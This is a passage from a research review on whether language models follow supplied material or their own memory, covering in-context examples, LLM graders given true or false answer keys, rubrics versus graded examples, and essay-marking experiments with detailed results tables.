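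Examples nevertheless made the model use its knowledge less. In economics, the share of answers worked out entirely from the formula fell from 100% to 80.3%, as the model began estimating some answers from the pattern in the examples. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7%, and the first example alone reduced it to 76.4%.

The change of method accounts for only about half of that loss. The accuracy of answers that still relied entirely on the formula also fell, from 88.3% to 78.2%. In geoscience, examples raised accuracy from 55.3% to 68.7%, partly because they contained needed information. On one problem about sediment settling in water, the model had learned the law but applied a change of depth in the wrong direction. The examples showed the right direction and raised accuracy from 26% to 100%.

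Jang and colleagues also measured probabilities inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they compared the formula's answer with the answer from a simple equation fitted to the ten examples. The figures are average changes in log-probability after adding the examples.

| Model | Answer fitted to the examples | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.37 | −1.70 |
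| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.82 | −1.39 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.77 | −0.89 |

These changes multiply the odds of the fitted answer relative to the formula's answer by roughly 20 to 70. If the examples had only taught the models to reply with a number, both answers should have become more likely. The formula's answer became less likely, so the examples did more than teach the answer format.

This is good evidence that examples can make a model rely less on memory. But the models relied more on the examples themselves, and their prompts contained no passage. If a prompt did include a passage, the same tendency might lead a model to imitate the example answers and neglect the passage.

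The result also contrasts with that of Zhou and colleagues, whose factual examples increased recall. The difference may arise because a model can follow the numerical pattern in ten sets of measurements without knowing any science. With a list of unrelated facts about the world, there is no such pattern to follow, and the model can easily answer from memory.

Jang and colleagues found that the models' internal states for different sciences became more alike when the prompt contained examples, which they interpret as a sign that the models were using less specialised knowledge. But the ten-example prompts also shared a layout, which alone could make the states more alike. The researchers did not alter any internal activity to test whether it caused the change in answers.

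A direct test would combine these methods. Researchers could repeat Zhou and colleagues' three-way comparison on a model with open weights, and measure how much copying and recall each contribute to the scores of the two answers. They could then insert the internal activity produced by the counterfactual examples into a run without examples. If this made the model follow the passage, it would provide the causal evidence that the teaching view lacks. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) offers a starting point, because it looks for activity that correlates with whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. For now, the idea that examples strengthen copying from supplied material, or weaken the recall that competes with it, is an inference from models' answers.

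## Whether a model marking answers follows the answer key

Marking answers is easier for a model than answering from a passage, because the answer key is short, the student's answer is next to it, and the model only has to decide whether the two agree. Models should therefore be most likely to rely on supplied material when marking answers.

A model that follows a correct answer key will also mark answers correctly. When the key is wrong, a mark can be a hallucination either because the key doesn't support it (unfaithful) or because it misjudges the answer (false). Two teams gave models false keys and reported seemingly opposite results. Lee and colleagues found in *Judging Against the Reference* that models often disregard the key. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that models defer to the key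 even when it is wrong.

### Four pairings of key and answer

Lee and colleagues took questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, SciQ (school science), PopQA (facts about people, books and other subjects) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). Each question had a correct answer key and a swapped one, and GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each key. Thirteen models marked both answers against both keys.

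For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the true key is Shere Khan and the swapped key is Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Key | Answer | Mark according to the key | Mark from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Right | Right |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Wrong | Right |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Right | Wrong |

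Their measure is the difference between two accuracies:

gap = A(true key) − A(swapped key)

Each A is the percentage of marks that agree with the key in use, averaged over the two answers. The gap is 0 for a model that always follows the key and 100 for one that always marks from memory, because that model gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong.

A third kind of marker gives credit only when the answer agrees with both the key and the marker's memory. It fails only on the last row, and its gap is 50. A marker that follows the key half the time and its memory the other half would have the same gap. A model that marked every answer wrong would have a gap of 0, so interpreting the gap also requires the results for each pairing.

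There were two main kinds of swap. In a random swap, the new key was an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, taken from another question in the set. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a mistake that someone might make. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, Gianluigi Buffon, the random key was "Joyce John II" and the plausible key was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

The table gives results for random swaps. The two middle columns show the pairings with a swapped key, and a model that followed the key would score 100 in both.

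| Model | Gap, Natural Questions | True answer marked wrong (%) | Answer matching the swapped key marked right (%) | Gap, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 91.7 | 26.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 91.8 | 50.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 74.1 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 64.6 | 74.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 88.7 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 13.8 |
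| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 2.3 |

Given the swapped key, GPT-4o behaved much like a marker that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the key and the marker's memory. It marked 91.7% of the true answers wrong, as the key required, but it also marked wrong most of the answers that matched the key. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to over-reliance on memorised knowledge, but a model marking only from memory would have marked the true answers right.

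Other models failed differently. On the science questions, Qwen2.5 72B marked true answers wrong only 23.1% of the time, so it often credited those answers from memory instead of following the key.

Larger models didn't generally follow the key better. The gap on Natural Questions was 23.7 for Qwen2.5 7B and 30.4 for Qwen2.5 32B. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to have mattered more than size, judging by the two versions of Qwen3 30B. But it did little for the smaller Qwen3 4B on science questions, where the gap was 44.3 without reasoning and 40.0 with it.

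### Strong memories and absurd keys

Several results link the gap to what the model has memorised. For most models, the gap was largest on SciQ, whose facts are stable and widely taught. On FreshQA, it was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have memorised firmly.

When Lee and colleagues also tried using a model's own wrong answer to a question as the swapped key, the gap nearly vanished. They conclude that models can carry out the marking procedure and fail only when the key contradicts their knowledge.

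This evidence is weaker than it looks. On these questions, the true key contradicts the model's belief, so a model that marked by its beliefs should have done worse with the true key than with the swapped one, giving a gap well below zero. Actual performance was about equal with both keys. Models may not be very confident in their wrong answers, and some of those answers barely differ from the key. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the key was "separationism".

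The strength of the memorised answer also can't explain why random swaps did so much more damage than plausible ones, because the true answer, and presumably the model's memory of it, is the same in both cases. GPT-4o gave credit to 71.2% of the answers that matched a plausible swapped key, compared with 26.8% for a random one. Its gap was 37.3 with random swaps and 13.0 with plausible ones.

The keys differ in how absurd they are. One random swap changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A human marker might suspect a misprint, and the standard prompt didn't tell the models what to do if the key contradicted what they had learned in training. Famous names also produced larger gaps than obscure ones. A model's training data probably includes enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but the model can't rule out someone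 who never appeared in that data.

Real mistakes in answer keys are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps, so the smaller gaps are probably the better guide to ordinary marking.

### Graded examples with swapped keys

If examples teach a model to rely on supplied material, graded examples with false answer keys should teach it to follow the key when marking. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which had one of the worst records on such keys.

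The standard prompt, taken from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, already contained 14 graded answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, all with the true key. The new prompt replaced most of these with 15 graded answers to the question about the World Cup goalkeeper. Five used the true key, Buffon, and ten used a false one, either Joyce John II or Jens Lehmann. In examples where the key was Joyce John II, that answer was marked correct and "Buffon" was marked incorrect.

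The experiment therefore compares two kinds of example and has no run without examples. In a separate prompt, the researchers kept the standard examples and added an instruction to mark only by the key, without outside knowledge. In another, they asked the model to give its reasoning before the mark. Each table cell gives GPT-4o's gap for random swaps, then for plausible ones.

| Question set | Standard prompt | Examples with swapped keys | Instruction to use only the key | Reasoning before the mark |
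|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.3 / 13.0 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 40.3 / 8.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 66.2 / 17.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 35.0 / 2.1 |

The examples narrowed the gap by a few points on three of the four sets when the swaps were random, but widened it on all four when they were plausible. The instruction narrowed it in all eight comparisons. These results count against the teaching view, especially since counterfactual examples had a large effect on question answering in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

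Differences between the two experiments could explain some of this. Zhou and colleagues' examples were varied and resembled each new question, while all the swapped-key examples here concern one question about football. A model might not learn a general rule about keys from a single question.

In the paper's appendix, the prompt with swapped-key examples ends with a line from the reasoning prompt, a reminder to give reasoning and then a final mark. If GPT-4o received that line, the experiment added both examples and a request for reasoning. On Natural Questions, reasoning by itself widened the gap with random swaps and narrowed it with plausible ones, so the examples might have helped slightly more with random swaps than the table suggests, and done more harm with plausible ones.

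Asking for reasoning did the most harm on science questions with random swaps. A gap of 66.2 is possible only if GPT-4o marked at least 32% of the true answers correct when the swapped key made them wrong, up from 14.5% with the standard prompt, so it was giving more credit from memory. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a correct mark into an incorrect one, and GPT-4o had overridden the key in all of them. For example, when the key and the answer were both "Bing Russell", it wrote that the key was incorrect and marked the answer wrong.

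Changing the model reduced the gap much more than any of these prompts did. With the best prompt, GPT-4o still had a gap of 22.5 on Natural Questions with random swaps, while GPT-5 had a gap of 2.8 with the standard prompt. This favours the redundancy view, which holds that training and instructions determine whether a model follows the key. But a prompt that gave swapped-key examples from many subjects and didn't ask for reasoning would be a fairer test of the teaching view.

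### False keys in physics

Yeadon and colleagues used 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers for an earlier study. Three people marked each answer using the question and a reference solution, and their majority mark was the standard. Five models released in late 2025 then marked the same answers with no key, with the true key and with a false one. The researchers also averaged the five models' marks into a "committee" mark.

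They measured error as a fraction of the marks available:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ| / aᵢ

Here mᵢ is the model's mark for answer i, hᵢ is the human mark, and aᵢ is the number of marks available. If the model gives zero to a perfect answer, the error is 1.

DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false keys by altering the true ones. It could multiply or divide a number by ten, flip a sign, double the main value, replace a zero with another number, or switch the letter in a multiple-choice answer. Each false key had to differ clearly from the true one but keep its format. Some of the questions ask for a purely verbal explanation, which none of these changes suits, so a few false keys may have been less misleading than intended.

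| Marker | No key | True key | False key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Individual human markers had an average error of 0.051 against the majority mark. Every model came closer to that level with a correct answer key, and did much worse with a false key than with no key. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks.

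Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the key instead of checking the physics, but the models defer only partly. Few of GPT-3.5's answers would match a false key, so a model that followed false keys strictly would give almost every answer zero. Since the average human mark was 61.6% of the marks available, that model's error would be about 0.62, about twice the committee's.

The 652 answers that deserved full marks show the same thing. With false keys, the models' average error on these was between 0.29 and 0.60, so they still awarded between 40% and 71% of the marks. The committee's ranking of the answers also stayed fairly close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.849 without a key and 0.772 with false keys. The correlation with false keys would be very unlikely if the committee had given nearly every answer zero.

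### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which answers the researchers paired with false keys. GPT-4o did worst when a false answer agreed with a false key. Yeadon and colleagues hardly tested that pairing, because they mostly tested correct answers against false keys, and GPT-3.5's wrong answers would match a false key only by accident.

When true answers were paired with a false key, the pairing both teams tested, Lee and colleagues' models often followed the key more closely. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked over 90% of the true answers wrong when a random false key contradicted them, while the models marking physics answers took away 29% to 60% of the marks. These figures aren't fully comparable, because a physics answer can earn partial credit and the physics prompt told the models to credit a correct alternative method. But they don't show that one team's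 models followed the key and the other's ignored it.

The teams also count success differently. When a wrong answer key leads a model to give a correct answer zero, Lee and colleagues count the mark as right because it is faithful to the key, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error because the answer was correct.

#### Newer models

Older models also reject correct answers that contradict a false key, although GPT-5 followed false keys much better than GPT-4o did. The models in the physics experiment are newer than most of the others, but *No Free Labels* (2025) tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on questions mostly about business and finance. It made wrong keys by editing true ones, and measured agreement with human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer itself, agreement was 0.46 without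 a key, 0.69 with a human-written true key and 0.21 with a wrong one. Most of the loss of agreement came from marking correct answers wrong.

Newer training may therefore explain why GPT-5 accepts a false answer that matches the key, but it isn't needed to explain the physics result. False keys also affect the newer models unequally, lowering Grok 4.1's accuracy far more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

#### False keys close to the truth

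A key that is wrong by a factor of ten still looks like an answer to the question. *No Free Labels* also tested the models with correct keys from other questions. Agreement with human markers was then 0.50, no worse than without a key. The models seem to have disregarded keys that were obviously irrelevant and followed ones that were slightly wrong.

This fits the difference between random and plausible swaps, but mainly for false answers that match the key. GPT-4o marked true answers wrong nearly as often with a random key (91.7%) as with a plausible one (96.6%). A random key may still look relevant because it names a person when the question asks for one.

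A model doesn't always follow the answer key, even when the key looks right. In *No Free Labels*, one wrong key swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. The prompt stated that the reference answer "is always correct", but GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the student model's correct answer. The researchers saw this several times with GPT-4o and never with the other models.

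#### Strict instructions

When Yeadon and colleagues added a key, they also told the model to be "strict about what earns credit". That instruction might lead a model to refuse marks for answers that don't match the key, even if it doesn't treat the key as reliable.

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) added a short "strict grader" text to prompts for marking a computer vision exam. This raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 marks out of 35. On a machine learning exam, the same text made ten models less accurate but improved seven that had been too generous.

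In the physics experiment, however, the prompt was equally strict with true and false keys. On answers that deserved full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 with no key and neutral wording, and 0.084 with a true key and strict wording. Strict wording without a false key therefore barely raised the error on correct answers. It may still have made the false keys more harmful. A run with false keys and neutral wording would test this.

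#### The strength of memorised knowledge

A model can recall who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The main physics prompts required a mark immediately, without written working, so a model often had no firm answer of its own to compare with the answer key.

An additional test with DeepSeek partly supports this. The last column is the error with a false answer key minus the error with no key.

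| DeepSeek marker | No key | True key | False key | Added by the false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2, immediate mark | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.184 |
| V3.2, told to reason first | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.253 | 0.145 |
| Reasoner model | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.391 | 0.288 |

Telling V3.2 to reason made it better at physics and somewhat less dependent on the false key. Without a key, the Reasoner model, which was trained to reason before answering, did as well as V3.2 did when told to reason. But it followed the false key more than V3.2 did with or without that instruction. A model that can find the right answer may still follow a false key.

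Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with random swaps. Asking GPT-4o to reason usually made it overrule the key more often, while GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B followed the key closely. Training in reasoning may also teach models to accept the terms of a task. The pattern didn't fully hold with plausible swaps, where asking GPT-4o to reason made it follow the key better.

Memorised knowledge also affects how much a correct key helps. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o chose the more correct of two answers. On questions it couldn't answer itself, its agreement with human markers was 0.28 without a key and 0.80 with a correct one. When the key was GPT-4o's own wrong answer, agreement fell to 0.14.

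More than one of these explanations can be true. The choice of pairings explains most of the apparent contradiction, and absurd keys explain much of GPT-4o's failure on the pairing that only Lee and colleagues tested thoroughly. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could give the models marking physics false answers that match the false keys, and compare results on questions about memorised facts with results on calculations.

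### What a true key does to generous and harsh marking

Most users will have a correct answer key, but it doesn't always help. Yeadon and colleagues looked at the physics answers where all five models agreed with each other but completely disagreed with the human markers.

| Unanimous error | No key | True key |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an answer the humans gave zero | 13 | 2 |
| Zero for an answer the humans gave full marks | 9 | 12 |

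The 13 cases of over-crediting were one-mark calculations with a plausible but wrong result. For the swimming pool, GPT-3.5 left out atmospheric pressure and gave about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. When given the correct number, the models rejected nearly all such answers.

A key is less useful when a correct answer differs from it in form. Without a key, the models rejected reasonable answers to estimation questions, such as how many books fit in a library, and sound explanations with unexpected wording. They also rejected 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. A single reference answer doesn't show how much variation to allow, and Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it can make the models stricter by giving them a narrower template.

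An increase from 9 to 12 is only three answers out of 1,151, and the instruction to be strict was added at the same time as the answer key. Unanimous errors of both kinds combined also fell from 22 to 14. The increase would mean little on its own, but other researchers have seen similar behaviour.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a model that sometimes graded a proof lower because its approach differed significantly from the instructor's. The model's grading also called for students to spell out more of their reasoning. Graduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of the solutions in 87% of cases and with the model in 67%.

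*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. In one test of 500 pairs, a reference answer raised a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. When models checked summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference summary led them to flag more correct sentences as errors. This second result is fragile, because its statistical significance depended on how the researchers scored the replies.

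Both the human and model physics markers had only a reference answer, not the official mark scheme. A scheme that listed acceptable alternatives and rounding limits, which a single correct answer leaves out, might have prevented some of the harsh marks.

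## Graded examples compared with rubrics

A teacher can explain in a rubric how far a student's answer may depart from the answer key, or show it with graded examples. To find out which works better, an experimenter would compare four otherwise identical prompts: one with neither, one with only the rubric, one with only the graded examples, and one with both. The main studies each compared only two or three of these.

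### Strict rubrics and lenient examples

Poličar and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. Teaching assistants on their bioinformatics course had marked 670 answers to 36 questions, each with one to four criteria. GPT-4o and five open models then labeled which criteria each answer met. Their prompts contained the rubric, up to ten graded answers, or both.

With only the rubric, the models credited fewer criteria than the assistants did. With only the examples, they credited more. With both, they were closest to the assistants on average, but they didn't make clearly fewer mistakes. This is possible because bias and accuracy are different things:

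accuracy = 1 − a − b  and  bias = a − b

Here a is the share of decisions where the model credits a criterion that the assistants did not, and b is the share where it denies credit that they gave. If a model gets 12% of decisions wrong, its bias is +12 points when every error is generous, −12 when every error is harsh, and 0 when the errors split evenly. An even split makes the class average fairer, but 12% of decisions are still wrong.

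A rubric may make models strict because they apply its wording literally. Poličar and colleagues warn that models can be "unpredictably pedantic" about criteria. A graded answer shows which loose wording the graders accept, but without a list of criteria the model may miss what an answer lacks. Examples alone worked well enough for simple questions but much less well for hard and open-ended ones, perhaps because ten graded answers can't cover everything students might write.

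The assistants had also revised the rubrics after comparing GPT-4o's marks with their own on these same answers. If those trial runs used the full prompt, the rubrics may suit that prompt best.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* tested whether a rubric adds anything to examples. GPT-4o marked proofs by mathematical induction, with five graded proofs in every prompt. One version of the prompt added a seven-item rubric covering steps such as proving the base case. The error measure is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes:

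RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² ]

Here mᵢ is the model's mark for answer i and hᵢ is the human mark, both out of 100. The last column gives the error of human graders in an earlier study.

| Question | Examples only | Examples and rubric | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 25.6 |

Only the gains on questions 3 and 4 were statistically significant. Adding the rubric also changed the task and the examples. GPT-4o made seven yes-or-no decisions instead of giving one overall mark, and the examples showed which items each proof had met. Splitting the task into steps could explain some of the gain.

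### What a rubric has to contain

*Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025) compares rubrics with examples directly. GPT-4o-mini labelled answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its prompt contained a model solution and either the question's rubric or up to five examples of each label.

On two sets of university statistics questions, the rubric beat even 15 examples, by about 10% on one set and 8% on the other, which supports the redundancy view. But on ASAP, a set of school questions, the rubric tied for the worst result of any prompt.

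The rubrics differ in how specific they are. One ASAP question asks how an author organised an article, and its rubric gives full marks to an answer that "fulfills all the requirements of the task". A statistics rubric requires the student to name or paraphrase a binomial procedure or an equivalent. Wei and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each rubric was to the model solution, and the average was 0.61 and 0.52 for the statistics sets and 0.23 for ASAP. Three sets of questions are too few to establish the cause, particularly as they also differ in subject and in the students' ages, but a rubric that never mentions the content of a good answer gives a model little to rely on.

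Golchin, Garuda and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders* that GPT-4's marks in three online courses were closest to the instructors' marks when it had both the instructors' answers and their rubrics.

More detail isn't always better. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) gave GPT-4o a rubric of three yes-or-no items for each of three physics exam questions, without an answer key or graded examples. They counted the answers on which its decisions differed from both human markers' decisions.

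On a question about a ball launched by a spring, GPT-4o with a detailed rubric differed from both markers on 18 of 83 answers (21.7%). Chen and Wan read these cases and found that the model was rejecting acceptable answers. Some students had left out the spring's final energy because it was zero, and others had described a height in words where the rubric gave a formula. Adding explanations that covered these cases reduced the number of disagreements to 8 (9.6%).

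GPT-4o marked answers to a question about colliding boulders less well when given explanations that experts had written in advance. The share of answers on which it differed from both markers rose from 19.5% to 32.5% under one set of instructions and from 20.8% to 29.9% under another. New explanations based on the model's own errors reduced the share to 18.2%. Because single runs varied a lot, Chen and Wan also ran two of the prompts five times and took the most common result for each answer. The share was then 26.0% with the plain rubric and 16.9% with the error-based explanations.

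They wrote these explanations after reading the answers and tested them on the same answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a new class.

An explanation based on observed errors works much like a graded example. In the marking prompt about the bag of crisps, a rubric line accepting "thinner air" could replace the graded answer that showed it was acceptable. Chen and Wan's results suggest that such lines can be very effective, but they did not test a prompt with graded examples for comparison.

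### Which graded answers to show

When a prompt has no answer key and no rubric, graded answers are the model's only guide to what the marker wants. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* also tested this case, on three sets of short answers. It compared prompts with no graded examples, five random ones, or the five most similar to the answer being marked. Software measured similarity by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The table shows GPT-4o's root mean square error out of 100.

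| Subject | No examples | Five random | Five similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Computer networks | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| School science | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

On the data structures questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks rose from 0.64 to 0.80 with random examples and to 0.88 with similar ones. A uniform shift can't change a correlation, so the examples did more than raise or lower all the marks equally. But the calculation pools answers to many questions. Examples that show generous marking on one question and harsh marking on another would raise the correlation even if the model became no better at ranking the answers to each question.

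Similar examples also let the model copy a mark instead of judging the answer. If a nearly identical answer got 80, the model can give 80. Comparing GPT-4o with a program that copies the mark of the most similar answer would show how much judgement GPT-4o adds.

In other experiments, the prompt always stated the criteria and only the examples varied. In *Criteria for Demonstration Examples for LLM Assessment of Science Essays*, Sheikhi Karizaki, Li and Passonneau had models decide whether each of six ideas about energy appeared in 60 school essays. GPT-4o was right 75.6% of the time with no examples, 83.9% with two, and 86.1% with three. The best set of three had two essays that contained the idea and one that didn't. The researchers tried 60 combinations of essays in this proportion, and the choice of essays made little difference.

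This suggests that the examples mainly showed where to set the threshold for answering "present". The ideas were present in 237 of the 360 cases, so a model that always answered "present" would have been right 65.8% of the time. Llama 3 8B, with no examples, was right 65.6% of the time and may have been answering "present" almost every time. An example without the idea shows that "absent" is sometimes the right answer.

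The choice of examples made a much larger difference in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, GUIDE, looks for pairs of graded answers that are close in meaning but have different marks. For each answer, the model explains why the answer deserves its mark and not the one above or below. GUIDE then searches for the set of examples that works best on a separate group of answers. The table compares GUIDE with other ways of choosing examples for GPT-4o-mini, all with the same rubric.

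| Examples | Physics (% correct) | Chemistry (% correct) | Teacher education (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set supplied with the questions | 74 | 69 | 59 |
| Most similar answers | 78 | 58 | 52 |
| Set chosen for accuracy (BRIDGE) | 90 | 76 | 66 |
| GUIDE | 92 | 80 | 71 |

The physics questions came with no expert examples, so the 74% is presumably for the rubric alone. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 75%. On this evidence, adding randomly chosen examples to a rubric barely helps, while carefully chosen ones can help a great deal.

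GUIDE's lead over BRIDGE is less certain. Chu and colleagues tested about 35 answers for each of the four chemistry tasks, so the gap between 76% and 80% is about six answers. They also report a 19% error rate for BRIDGE on the physics questions, which doesn't fit an accuracy of 90%. And because GUIDE changes both the examples and the written reasons, part of its advantage may come from the reasons, which are close to extra lines in the rubric when they explain why an answer misses the next mark.

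Similar answers were the best examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, but in Chu and colleagues' study they did worse than the fixed set in two of three subjects. Those two subjects had only about 100 to 140 graded answers to choose from, so the most similar one may not have been very similar. The prompt also contained a rubric, so a similar answer had less to add.

Older models sometimes got worse with examples. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* (Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, 2024) measured agreement with human markers using a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. On answers to US citizenship questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.32 with three, while GPT-4 hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87). Models sometimes repeated the examples' scores, and the study's software took the last whole number in each reply as the mark, so some of the recorded marks may be wrong.

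### Scored essays

Marking essays depends more on overall judgement than marking short answers does, and scored examples can make a model's essay marks look far better than they are. Yeadon and colleagues used 60 scripts from a physics course, each containing five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as the history of electricity. Five human markers had scored every script out of 100. The five models that had marked the physics questions then scored the scripts in three ways: with no guidance, with the human markers' guidance on relevant course content, and with that guidance plus five scored scripts.

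The scored scripts ranged from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks. The test used the remaining 55 scripts, or 275 essays. The committee's error is the average distance between its mark and the mean human mark for each script.

| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation | Committee's error | Committee's rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66.3 | 6.1 | – | – |
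| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and scored scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The guidance alone made little difference to the committee. Adding the scored scripts cut its error by three-quarters and reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error to 3.4, from 25.1 without guidance. But the models' ranking of the scripts remained unrelated to the human ranking. The scored scripts helped the models match the usual range of marks, in the sixties, but apparently didn't help them judge which scripts deserved higher marks.

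A marker could get a lower error without reading the essays at all. The human markers barely agreed with one another: the average rank correlation between two of them was 0.054. If s is the standard deviation of one marker's scores and r is the correlation between two markers, the mean of five markers' scores has a standard deviation of roughly

s × √[ r + (1 − r)/5 ]

With s = 6.1 and r = 0.054, the standard deviation of the mean scores is about 3.0. If the mean scores follow a normal distribution, they differ from their overall average by about 2.4 marks on average. Someone who gave every script 66 would therefore be off by about 2.4 marks on average, compared with 3.2 for the committee.

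Low agreement between the human markers also limits what the test can show about ranking. By the same reasoning, a sixth human marker's scores should correlate at only about 0.11 with the mean of the other five. The committee's correlation with scored scripts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.28. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a committee that ranks essays at random from one that ranks them as well as a typical human marker.

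The fall in error still fits the recognition view, which holds that graded examples mainly set the range of marks. Yeadon and colleagues could test this further by replacing the five scored essays with one sentence giving the average and spread of the human marks. They could also shuffle the marks among the essays. If the error stayed low in both cases, the content of the essays would not affect it.

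### Invented criteria, misquotations and false feedback

In marking, hallucination would mean applying a criterion that isn't in the rubric, quoting something the student never wrote, or giving feedback that is false or that the answer doesn't support. A marker can do any of these and still give the correct mark. A wrong mark isn't necessarily a hallucination, because a marker can read the answer and the rubric accurately but misjudge whether "thinner air" is close enough to "lower pressure".

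*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* uses "hallucination" more broadly, to cover responses that are inaccurate or inconsistent with the grading criteria. It presents examples as a way to reduce hallucination, but it measures only the error in the marks and leaves the quality of the feedback for future work. To stop the model from inventing rubric items, the researchers used software that forced its reply into a fixed form.

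Wei and colleagues checked the explanations that came with the marks. For each set of statistics questions, they took 50 answers that the model had correctly labelled as partially correct and 50 that it had labelled differently from the human markers.

| Question set | Model's label | Explanation justifies the label (%) | Explanation favours clarity or style over the rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
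| ISTUDIO | Same as human | 96 | 26 |
| CLASSIFIES | Same as human | 76 | 38 |
| ISTUDIO | Different | 42 | 46 |
| CLASSIFIES | Different | 16 | 76 |

On CLASSIFIES, about a quarter of the correct labels came with an explanation that didn't justify them, but all of these labels would count as successes when measuring accuracy. The last column is the closest measure here to a count of invented criteria, because the model was prompted to put understanding ahead of precise expression. But Wei and colleagues checked only explanations based on a rubric, so their results don't show whether graded examples would have made the explanations better or worse.

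Deng, Farber and colleagues found a model inventing students' answers (*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-72B a science question, a reference answer and a list of possible verdicts, and replaced the student's answer with the word "solution". The model gave full or partial credit in 9.6% of cases. In one, it praised the student for correctly explaining why the liquids in two cups would have the same mass. Deng and colleagues think it had reconstructed this explanation from the question and the reference answer.

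In another test, software replaced words in a student's good answer about the hardness of topaz with supposed synonyms, making it nearly nonsensical. The model rejected the altered answer, partly on the grounds that the student had named quartz, but the answer didn't contain that word. A human marker might also have rejected the answer, so the mark alone wouldn't show that the model had made up the mention of quartz.

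The 9.6% measures undeserved credit rather than invented content. The model may have given some of that credit without inventing anything, and it may have invented things about answers it rejected. None of the prompts contained graded examples. These might help, for instance if one showed an empty answer with a mark of zero, but they would also put other students' words in the prompt, and the model could attribute those words to the wrong student.

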